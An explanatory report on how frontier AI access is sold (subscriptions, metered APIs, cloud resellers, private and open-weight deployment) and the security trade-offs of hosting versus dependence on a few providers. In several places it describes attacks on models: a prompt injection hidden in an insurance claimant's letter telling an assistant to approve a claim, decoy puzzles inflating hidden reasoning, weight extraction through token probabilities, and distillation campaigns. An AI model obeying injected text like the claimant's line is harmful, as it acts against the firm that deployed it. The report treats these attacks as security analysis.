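# Business models for frontier AI access and their security implications

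## How frontier AI is sold and who controls what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model. The companies that train the strongest models mostly keep the weights and sell access, so very few users have a copy. The customer sends text, and the provider runs the model on it and sends text back. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, calls this arrangement Model-as-a-Service and attributes it to the chips, data and engineering skill needed to train and run a large model, which few organisations have.

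A business that builds a product on a rented model depends on a part that another company can replace, reprice or withdraw. People who work on AI security disagree about whether this is good. Some regard hosting as a safeguard, since a provider that sees the traffic can catch misuse and repair faults for everyone at once. Others worry about how many systems now depend on a few companies, and some of them conclude that customers should hold the weights themselves. They disagree partly because they lump together different harms. A deployed system (the working product, with its prompts, tools and data) can stop working, it can keep working but become easier to attack, or its data or access to the model behind it can reach people who shouldn't have it. The same practice can reduce one of these harms and increase another. For example, a provider that stores every request can more easily spot an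 attacker, but someone could steal the customers' text it has stored.

### Ways of buying access

Most people use frontier models through a subscription to a chat application. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* lists OpenAI's US monthly prices in October 2026 as $0 for Free, $8 for Go, $20 for Plus, and $100, $200 or $500 for the three levels of Pro. OpenAI also seeks advertising revenue from its free and cheapest paid plans. In early 2026, its *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced a test of ads on Free and Go in the United States and promised to keep the more expensive plans ad-free. By June, the plan list on OpenAI's *Pricing* page had a notice that Go may include ads.

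Developers buy access through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The provider charges by the token, a word or part of a word, at a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it receives. Most products with built-in AI work this way, and their users may never learn which company's model they are using.

Customers can also buy access through a cloud company, which may or may not operate the service itself. Anthropic's *Pricing* page describes two arrangements. On Amazon Bedrock and one version of the Google Cloud offering, the cloud company operates the service, sets regional prices and invoices the customer. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service and meters usage, while Amazon's marketplace only handles the billing, as a single line of "consumption units" worth one cent each. The two Amazon products are easy to confuse because they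 have similar names and offer the same family of models. Smaller resellers and gateways also pass requests along for a fee. Without extra technical tools, a customer has to trust such a firm about which model it is using, and some resellers abuse this.

In a private deployment, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Zhou and colleagues describe this as common in finance, healthcare and government. A restricted access programme is technically similar to the ordinary API, but the provider vets customers first. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity model and a life-sciences model this way, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for the same two fields. Finally, some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights under a licence that lets anyone download and run them. The developer may earn nothing from downloads but can still sell a hosted version to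 people who would rather not run their own servers.

The table shows what is usual under each arrangement, but individual contracts vary, especially for private deployments. The last column covers only parties other than the customer, because the customer can always leave.

| Way of buying | How the seller earns | Who can change the model | Who sees the data | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
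| Free plan | Advertising, upgrades to paid plans, sometimes use of the content | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Paid subscription | Fixed fee per person, credits for extra use | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Metered API | Fee per token | Provider; the customer chooses among versions on offer | Provider | Provider |
| Cloud company | Fee per token, under the cloud company's or the developer's prices | Model developer, within what the operator offers | Whichever company operates the service | Either company |
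| Reseller | Fee or margin on each request | Upstream provider; the reseller can also switch models | Reseller and upstream provider | Either company |
| Private deployment | Negotiated contract | Provider supplies versions; the contract settles who installs them | Customer, and the provider as far as the contract allows | Provider, on the contract's terms |
| Restricted programme | Fee per token | Provider | Provider | Provider, which can also expel a single customer |
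| Downloaded weights | Often nothing directly; licence fees or hosting | Customer | Customer, or the firm whose servers it rents | Nobody at a distance; the licensor can go to court |

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, think the choice of market affects how much security a provider builds. They expect government and business buyers to be more risk-averse than consumers and so to demand more safety and security. Consumers, they say, know much less about what they are buying, and part of the harm from a bad product falls on people who never bought it. They add that when a developer uses its own models internally, there are no outside customers to exert pressure, and governments see little of that use.

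### What happens to the customer's data

Providers' terms partly support this. Anthropic may train on conversations from its individual plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra) unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on customers' content from Team and Enterprise plans. Paying more for an individual plan does not remove the need to opt out, since Ultra, the top individual plan, has the same training term as Free. Only Enterprise customers get audit logs and can set their own data retention period, so a small firm on the Team plan gets the no-training default but cannot choose how long its data is kept.

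Google instead bases its policy for Gemini API developers on whether they pay. It uses what free users send to improve its products, but not what paying users send. A one-person business that pays by the token therefore gets a protection from Google that Anthropic's chat plans give by default only to organisations. These policies probably reflect both the risk aversion that Gertz and Kilcrease describe and the old habit among software firms of selling administrative controls as an upgrade, though the terms alone cannot confirm either.

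A provider can promise not to train on a customer's text and still keep a copy of it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the Fable models, the company's most capable generally available ones, require 30 days of retention by default, including for businesses, so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, eligible customers can continue to use Fable 5.2 with no retention. For other customers, Anthropic holds a month of prompts, which helps it detect attackers but would expose more data if someone broke in.

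### Which model answers

The model name a customer requests may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in OpenAI's price list *Flagship models*. It may also be an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time, such as chat-latest in the same list. Software that requests an alias gets improvements without being changed, but it also gets regressions, which are things the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

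A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the default snapshot as gpt-6-astra, with no date, so developers have to read the documentation to learn how firmly that name is tied to one version. Google warns that its preview models may change before they become stable. Chat applications also use their own names. According to OpenAI's ChatGPT rate card, the product called GPT-6 Pro runs GPT-6 Astra, while the one called GPT-6 runs a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol.

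Providers may also use routing, in which software chooses the model that answers each request. OpenAI presented GPT-5 in 2025 as a system made of a fast model, a slower one for harder reasoning, and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation, the expected difficulty, the tools needed and what the user has asked for. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole series, concludes that "the model" and "the deployed system" are now hard to separate. Anthropic uses routing for safety. When its safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2, in most applications a cybersecurity query goes to the older Opus 4.8 and a biology query goes to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to configure this fallback themselves. A hospital that tested its assistant on Fable may therefore get answers to important biological questions from a model it never tested,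 unless it has joined the verification programme or planned for the fallback.

Providers eventually retire every hosted version of a model, and requests to it fail after the retirement date. The notice period is the time between the announcement and that date. OpenAI's list already marks the dated GPT-4.1 snapshots as deprecated, the usual label for a version due to be retired. Deprecation also affects customers who paid to fine-tune one of these snapshots, that is, to train it further on their own examples. They cannot run the fine-tuned model without OpenAI, which has closed fine-tuning to new users and serves existing fine-tuned models only until it deprecates the base model.

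### One request through five layers

Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted model into five layers, ordered from the provider's assets outward: model supply, inference runtime, interface and metering, context assembly, and output. A request travels through them in a different order. Suppose an insurer has built an assistant on a provider's public API, and a claims handler asks it whether a policy covers a burst pipe.

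In the first step, context assembly, the insurer's own software combines the insurer's standing instructions, the handler's question, the policy from a database and the claimant's e-mailed letter. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. Zhou and colleagues stress that nothing in current models enforces the difference between an instruction from the insurer and a sentence in the letter. If the claimant has hidden a line in the letter telling the assistant to approve the claim, this prompt injection may work. The provider can train a model to resist such lines, but the insurer decides what text goes in and what the assistant may do afterwards.

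The assembled text then reaches the interface, where a gateway checks the insurer's key, applies rate limits and content rules, and counts tokens for the bill. Up to this point the insurer could inspect everything. Now it must trust the provider, which has a claimant's letter and returns an answer with its own statement of which model ran and how many tokens it used. If the insurer buys through a reseller, it must trust both companies, and it may have no contract with the provider.

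The inference runtime sits behind the gateway and feeds requests to the chips. To keep costs down, it processes several customers' requests together and stores its work on the opening of a prompt, to reuse when the same opening appears again. Replies start sooner when work is reused, which can reveal that somebody has sent that text before. An audit that Zhou and colleagues summarise found that, in the second half of 2024, 8 of 17 commercial API providers showed signs of such caching, and 7 of the 8 shared the cache between users. With a shared cache, a patient outsider could guess at another customer's prompt and use the response time to check the guess. Providers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, but they then lose most of the savings from reuse.

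The runtime executes the model's weights. These belong to the model supply layer, as do the training that taught the model what to refuse and any fine-tuned additions. If the provider moves an alias to a new snapshot, this layer changes, and the insurer's assistant may behave differently even though the insurer's software is the same.

The answer and the charge for it return through the interface. The answer then goes to the output layer, where the handler reads it or a tool acts on it. A successful injection produces a misleading paragraph if the assistant can only write a summary, but it can move money if the assistant is able to release payments.

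How much of this can the customer check? Zhou and colleagues give an exact definition of what it would mean for the service to match the contract. Let M* be the model the customer contracted for and S the system that actually answers. For every request x, two conditions have to hold:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) and M*(x) are the probability distributions over the answers the two systems would give to x. D measures how far apart these distributions are, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences between machines. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, π converts that number into a charge using the published price list, and c is the amount billed. Serving a cheaper model under the same name breaks the first condition, and inflating the token count breaks the second.

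A customer cannot tell from individual answers whether the provider has substituted another model or overcharged. Models pick their words partly at random, so different replies don't prove that different models wrote them. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which the customer pays for but cannot see. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which the hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one. Statistical tests can compare many answers, but they need the original weights as a reference. For a closed model, they can show only that the service has drifted from its own earlier behaviour, and they cannot verify billing. Stronger methods would have the provider use cryptography or special hardware to prove what it ran. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, customers and developers could deploy 20 by themselves, and none of those 20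 was a cryptographic or hardware method.

For assurance, customers rely on contract, reputation and law, as they do with an auditor or a bank, much more than on anything they can measure. None of this is evidence that the large providers cheat.

### What access costs

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, good models one or two steps below the top, both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A team of ten that sends 200 million tokens a month to either model and receives 40 million back pays 200 × $2 = $400 for input and 40 × $10 = $400 for output, or $800 a month in total.

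| What the team buys | Price | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 by API | $2 in, $10 out per million tokens | $800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or, from 1 December, Gemini 4 Argon by API | $4 in, $20 out | $1,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 by API | $8 in, $40 out | $3,200 |
| Ten standard business seats | $25 each, billed monthly | $250 |
| Ten premium business seats | $125 each, billed monthly | $1,250 |

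Discounts and surcharges can change these figures substantially. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait for batch processing, which would cut the Sonnet bill to $400, and 10% more to guarantee that processing stays in the United States. Prices also change when a temporary discount ends. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon at half its standard rate, through credits, until 30 November, according to its *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* page, so the same traffic that cost $800 in November costs $1,600 in December.

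Anthropic's Team plan and OpenAI's ChatGPT Business each charge $25 a month for a standard seat, or $20 a month on an annual contract. Seats are an imperfect substitute for API access, because a seat lets a person work in the provider's applications, while the API lets the team build its own product. Still, for people who only want to use the model, ten standard seats cost less than a third of the cheapest API bill in the table, provided that the seats allow that much use.

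Flat prices are difficult for providers because the fee stays fixed while every token costs money to produce. With the team's mix of input and output, $25 buys about 7.5 million tokens at Sonnet's list price. A person who asks a few questions a day will use far less. An agent, a program that lets the model work through a long task in many steps, can use far more because it typically sends the accumulated text again at each step. A hundred steps a day at 100,000 tokens each make 10 million input tokens, or $20 a day at list price. If nine tenths of those tokens come from the cache, at Sonnet's 10 cents per million, the daily cost falls to about $2.90 plus a charge for writing to the cache, but the total still passes $25 within nine days. List prices include the provider's margin, so the company may not lose money on such a user, but the heaviest users can consume far more than the average.

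Providers respond by limiting use. Anthropic gives individual subscribers one allowance for every five hours and another for every week, and Max subscribers get five times the Pro allowance. On Ultra, it lifts the five-hour limit for verified accounts and sets the weekly limit at ten times Pro's. It restricts its best model, Fable, further. Pro subscribers must buy credits to use it, and Max and Ultra subscribers can use at most half of their weekly allowance on it. According to OpenAI's *Sign up for ChatGPT Business*, a Premium seat costs five times as much as a Standard seat, includes five times the use, and has no five-hour limit. Buyers cannot work out beforehand how many tokens a seat includes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business General FAQ* explains that the included use has no single dollar equivalent because consumption depends on the model and the task. A provider can also reduce the allowance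 without changing the price. IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026 for new subscribers to the $200 plan, while some existing subscribers kept the old allowance for another month.

For a customer who relies on a subscription for daily work, reaching the usage limit is a small version of the first kind of harm, because the system stops until the limit resets or someone buys credits. Large customers increasingly pay for what they use instead of having a fixed limit. Under Anthropic's current Enterprise contracts, the seat fee includes no usage, and Anthropic bills every token on top at API rates. In exchange, there are no plan or seat limits, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan* page. The main risk for these customers is then a large bill, and outsiders can exploit it. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which someone plants decoy puzzles in a web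 page that a model will read. The model gives the same answer but does far more hidden reasoning, with slowdowns of up to 46 times on one standard set of questions, and whoever pays for the request also pays for the extra reasoning.

Flat prices also explain why providers want subscribers to use the providers' own applications, where the provider controls how much text each step resends, what comes from the cache and when to pause. An outside tool that signs in with a customer's subscription can run all night on settings chosen by a firm that doesn't pay for the tokens. Providers presumably also want to keep customers away from rival applications, but how much this matters to them can't be determined from price lists. Anthropic's current solution is to give Max, Ultra and Team subscribers a separate monthly API credit, which lets them run their own programs with metered use. A team with three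 standard and two premium seats gets $260 a month, and Anthropic never charges API use to the plan itself. Someone who instead builds a process on a subscription and an outside tool depends on the provider's rules about tools as much as on the model, and can lose the process even while the model is working normally.

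## The case that hosted, paid access makes AI safer

People who see hosting as a safeguard argue that a provider can limit or cut off an attacker just as it can a paying customer. As long as the model stays on the provider's servers, every user has to go through a company that can monitor use, refuse requests and change its rules later. The large laboratories make this case mainly for the strongest models. OpenAI and Google both signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published in July in defence of open-weight models. In an Anthropic statement the same month, chief executive Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that the company had ever sought to ban the category.

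### From publishing models to renting them

When OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, it worried that people might use the model to write phishing e-mails, so it released smaller versions first. It published the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse, as OpenAI (2024) recounted in a comment to a US government agency. It kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research and safety work, few companies could afford to run such a large model, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict what people would build with its models, the company wrote, "it feels inherently safer to release them via an API". At first it reviewed every application before launch, and it cut off uses such as spam and harassment.

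Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford named this approach and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model but limits what they can do with it, which Shevlane calls use controls. The developer also stops them from getting round those limits by altering or copying the model, which he calls modification controls. Use controls are fragile without modification controls, because anyone who has the weights of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can retrain it to comply.

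Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated which pieces of information to publish. Shevlane thought this was the wrong question for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information enables only the good ones. Researchers at Microsoft had once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, since its output was often offensive. The release was useless except to people who found substitute code online, and they got the whole chatbot. Information also spreads beyond the people who first receive it, and nobody can take it back. But people can use a model without learning how to rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to ordering DNA from a laboratory that screens each order, prints the DNA for the customer and keeps the printer.

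### Four powers of a host

First, hosting lets the provider watch for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, detection tools, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity, and investigators work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its defences. OpenAI gives the example of a joint operation with Microsoft against state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argues that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and OpenAI would never have encountered them. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules (OpenAI, 2025).

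Hosting a model lets a provider learn things about misuse that would be hard to learn any other way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. A security firm that finds such malware has only the finished product, whereas Anthropic could study how the group made it and identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted. But the group had also stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, so monitoring did not prevent serious harm. Reports like this also cover only the misuse that a provider has caught, so we can't tell from them how much it missed.

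The provider can also close accounts. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than 16 times as many. These totals include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location, and one person can open many accounts, so they don't measure the number of dangerous people. Providers have milder measures too. Anthropic's usage policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), lets the company block or modify individual answers, and Shevlane points out that a host can withdraw a single capability from everyone if it turns out to be unsafe. None of these measures works on a downloaded model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which considers Anthropic's security argument sound in principle, notes that nobody can revoke a download or limit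 the rate at which a model runs on someone else's hardware.

When someone finds a way round a safeguard, the provider can fix the safeguard for all customers at once. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which researchers spent less than $20 to recover one layer of the weights of OpenAI production models. They exploited an API feature that returned the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. Providers then restricted such features, and customers didn't have to install a patch. Their review also describes many other defences that only the provider can install, such as a safety classifier that screens for prohibited content.

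The first three powers only matter if the provider also keeps the weights from thieves and rivals. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. Rivals can get part of the benefit without the weights through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Because Anthropic hosts the models, it could see MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

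It is less clear how much a rival gains this way. Gudibande and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that models trained to imitate a stronger one mostly picked up its style and rarely its knowledge or ability. Amodei, by contrast, believes that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Both may be right, since the recent campaigns were very large and aimed at specific skills such as coding and tool use. Amodei is also arguing for a crackdown on distillation that would benefit Anthropic commercially.

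### What payment adds

A provider could exercise all four powers over a free service. Charging helps mainly by making customers easier to identify and large numbers of accounts more expensive to run.

Identity checks don't require payment, but they fit easily into a commercial relationship. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* begins, "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." For some uses, Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar requirements for certain models and features, and OpenAI may check the information against official business or tax records. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to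 return under the same identity.

Billing records help connect accounts that look separate. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. No single request would have revealed this coordination, because many prompts in such campaigns look like ordinary work.

Rate limits cap how many requests an organisation can send in a given period, and spend limits cap its monthly bill. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says they exist "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity", so there would be limits even if nobody misused the service. A new customer starts with low limits, which rise with its usage history and standing. *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, also from Anthropic, says that customers cannot raise their limits by making a deposit or purchase. On Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic raises limits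 as a customer builds a history of paid invoices. An attacker with money therefore also needs time or many accounts. The distillers spread sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account, which could easily pass for a developer's normal use.

Payment can also mislead the provider about who is using the model. Someone who steals an API key appears to be the customer who pays for it and benefits from that customer's good record. In one case Anthropic reports, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

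### The comparison with hosted software

Ordinary software went through a similar change. When a vendor finds a hole in a program that customers have installed on their own machines, it publishes a patch, which each customer has to notice, test and install. Criminals race to attack those who haven't done so yet. When the program runs on the vendor's servers, as web mail does, the vendor can fix the hole once for all its customers. Shevlane presents hosted AI as part of this wider move to software as a service, and in 2020 OpenAI was already advertising constant upgrades to keep its users up to date.

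The comparison works well for the parts of the service around the model, such as the gateway, the account system and the limits on use. These are conventional software, and engineers can read the code they are changing. The restriction on token probabilities was this kind of repair. It could inconvenience customers with a good use for the feature, but it didn't alter what the model had learned.

The comparison fails for the model itself, because the weights contain no line with the rule "refuse to write malware" that engineers could find and correct. They usually have to train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, which changes numbers that the model also uses for other tasks. In a study that Zhou and colleagues review, even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safety training. A provider that repairs its own model presumably takes more care and tests the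 result, so we can't infer from the study how often repairs backfire. But it is good evidence that training for one purpose can unintentionally affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to be more suspicious of requests about computer intrusions might help fewer criminals but also refuse to explain a security alert to a hospital's IT staff.

Updates to a model are harder to test than updates to ordinary software. A software vendor can rerun a program's old tests and expect the same input to give the same result, but a model's behaviour varies, and customers use it for purposes the provider has never seen. Whether updates do more good than harm in practice has to be measured. A central fix also doesn't change the customer's own settings, such as an assistant's permission to make payments.

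### What the argument needs

Four things have to be true for hosting to make AI safer in the way its supporters expect:

1. The provider detects serious misuse, and does so early enough to limit the damage. This is difficult when attackers use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some do, because each provider then sees only part of the operation.
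2. The provider knows who its customers are. Otherwise a banned attacker can return under another name, and the provider may punish the victim of a stolen key.
3. Repairs don't introduce new faults that cancel out their benefit. Customers' own systems count here, including those that worked well before the repair.
4. Hosted models stay ahead of the models that anyone can download.

No provider can secure the fourth condition alone, because it depends on what other developers release. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) argued that the value of structured access depends on a "non-trivial" gap between closed and open models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of American frontier models in July 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to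 act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), expects open models to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

If that is right, hosting mostly delays misuse. Refusing an attacker's request achieves little when a model they can download for free would do the same job, so refusals protect only against what hosted models can do and downloadable ones can't yet. The delay can still give defenders time to use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have equally powerful tools. Lehane calls this period the "defenders window", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Greg Brockman. How much it helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. A few months may be enough to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, but Amodei thinks that defence against a dangerous virus would take years even in the best case. If so, a lead of a few months would help little against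 a virus.

Some critics doubt that hosting withholds much dangerous help even now. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that closed models can give much the same written help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons through their APIs as open ones, and that the harder obstacles are practical skill, materials and access to a laboratory. It adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. The first objection depends on how well providers detect and refuse dangerous requests. An API that reliably blocks them doesn't give the same help, but keeping the model on a server does nothing to stop a request that the provider lets through.

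### The single point of failure

The July letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. But it argues that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models, so they have a commercial interest too, but the risk of relying on a few providers follows from the safety case itself. A faulty fix reaches customers as quickly as a good one, and a provider that can close a criminal's account can close a hospital's by mistake. A break-in could expose both the weights and customers' stored text.

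Shevlane anticipated a related objection, that structured access concentrates power among developers. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law bans shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubted that open release spreads power very evenly, because people who already have money, data or legal authority can often do more with the same tool; employees, for example, can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

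These are reasonable answers to who should decide, but they do much less for a customer whose service has stopped, and giving governments a say lets another party stop it. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to a powerful model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all non-US users, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported.

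## The case that dependence on a few providers is a security risk

Anthropic's halt in June 2026 affected otherwise unrelated customers because they shared a supplier. Security researchers worried about this shared dependence long before companies sold access to frontier models, and they first argued at length that it was a risk in the case of Microsoft Windows.

### One flaw in many machines

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly endangered the societies that relied on it. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so most home computers had the same weaknesses. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, which copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread through millions of Windows machines because an attack that worked on one worked on nearly all. The report called this uniformity a monoculture,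 after the farming practice of planting a single crop. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust trial published the report, though Geer and his colleagues said they had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means having a spare, like a hospital's backup generator. It protects well against random faults but does little against an attack that works on both the original and the spare. Protecting against that kind of attack takes diversity, which means having a different kind of machine. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

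Identical spares can also fail together by accident. *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) describes OpenAI's account of an outage on 21 November 2026. Scheduled maintenance knocked out both copies of a database that the company used to check customers' identities. The outage lasted 211 minutes, and at its worst 75% of requests to ChatGPT and the API failed.

To see what sharing does to risk, suppose that 100 firms each use a hosted model that is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If every firm has its own provider and the providers fail independently, the chance that exactly k firms are down at a given moment is

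P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k firms out of 100. Adding up the values from k = 10 to k = 100 gives about 1.1 in 10 billion, which amounts to one hour in a million years. If all the firms share one provider, they are all down for the same 44 hours every year. The table adds a case closer to the real market, with four providers that serve 25 firms each.

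| Arrangement | Each firm is down | At least 10 firms are down | At least 50 are down | All 100 are down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent providers | 44 hours a year | Under 0.01 seconds | Practically never | Practically never |
| Four independent providers | 44 hours | 174 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| One provider | 44 hours | 44 hours | 44 hours | 44 hours |

Each firm loses 44 hours in every row, so a firm that looks only at its own service has no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. The arrangement does matter to people who need at least some of the firms to be working. If one hospital's system fails, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but they can't if every hospital in the region has the same problem. Going from one provider to four makes medium-sized failures more common, because four companies can each take down 25 firms. But the time during which at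 least half the firms are down falls from 44 hours to 1.3. This assumes that providers fail independently, which may not be true if they rent from the same cloud company.

The comparison with Windows also needs some adjustment, because a worm had to travel between millions of separate machines, whereas a hosted model runs in data centres under one company's control. With hosted models, the attack technique spreads instead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious prompt can mislead every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement can then look like confirmation. For example, a hidden line of text that fools one insurer's claims assistant may well fool another insurer's assistant built on the same model.

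But when providers fix flaws centrally, they remove one of the conditions that made the Windows monoculture so dangerous, which was the reliance on users to install patches. The Slammer worm could still spread six months after Microsoft issued the patch because many home users didn't know how to install it and some operators of critical systems were afraid to change anything that worked.

### Different models, similar mistakes

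Buying from several providers protects against bad answers only if their models make mistakes on different questions. Research on shared mistakes of this kind has focused mostly on hiring and lending, under the name algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Bommasani and colleagues followed in 2022 with a measure of the extent to which systems built on shared components reject the same people.

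*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were individually accurate, even if different companies had made them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) further complicates the case against relying on a few providers. In its simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company, and sharing a provider did not predict the harmful kind of correlation.

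These results differ on how much the developer matters, perhaps because exam questions and trading decisions are very different tasks. In all of them, though, better models tend to fail more alike, so a second provider probably adds less diversity than it used to. A distilled model may add even less. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects in a large model can pass unnoticed to models distilled from it, in which case a customer who buys both has the same weakness in each. A second provider can still help with outages, because two models that make identical mistakes can run in separate data centres.

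Raghavan has since argued that people worry too much about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, imagine 100 candidates applying to 90 firms with one job each. Ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, so sharing changes who is left out but not how many. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a varied set of algorithms uses more information if each is about as good as the shared one.

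This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs is fixed. It doesn't help much with outages or attacks, because when one hospital's assistant stops working, no other hospital gains one.

### Who bears the loss

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Its first example is fraud at cash machines. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint, the burden of proof was on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where it was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

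The same reasoning applies to a rented model whenever the customer loses more from a failure than the provider does. The team in the price comparison above pays $800 a month for API access, or about $1.10 an hour, so an outage of three and a half hours costs the provider less than $4 in fees from this team. If the outage leaves ten people idle who each cost their employer $60 an hour, the team loses $2,100. Unless a contract or a court shifts some of that loss to the provider, the provider has little direct reason to spend more than a few dollars on preventing the outage. The provider may still fear that the team will leave, though this depends on how hard leaving is.

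Competition would help if buyers could recognise good security. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they can't. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect a bad one and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a software company that spends more on security can't charge for it if customers see no difference. Anderson and Tyler Moore later repeated the point, as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007): "Most users cannot tell good security from bad".

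Customers of AI providers can compare prices and try out the models, but they can't inspect how a provider guards stored prompts, and they rarely learn the cause of even a visible failure. Wu (2026) found in *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages, that 95% of vendors' status reports gave no root cause.

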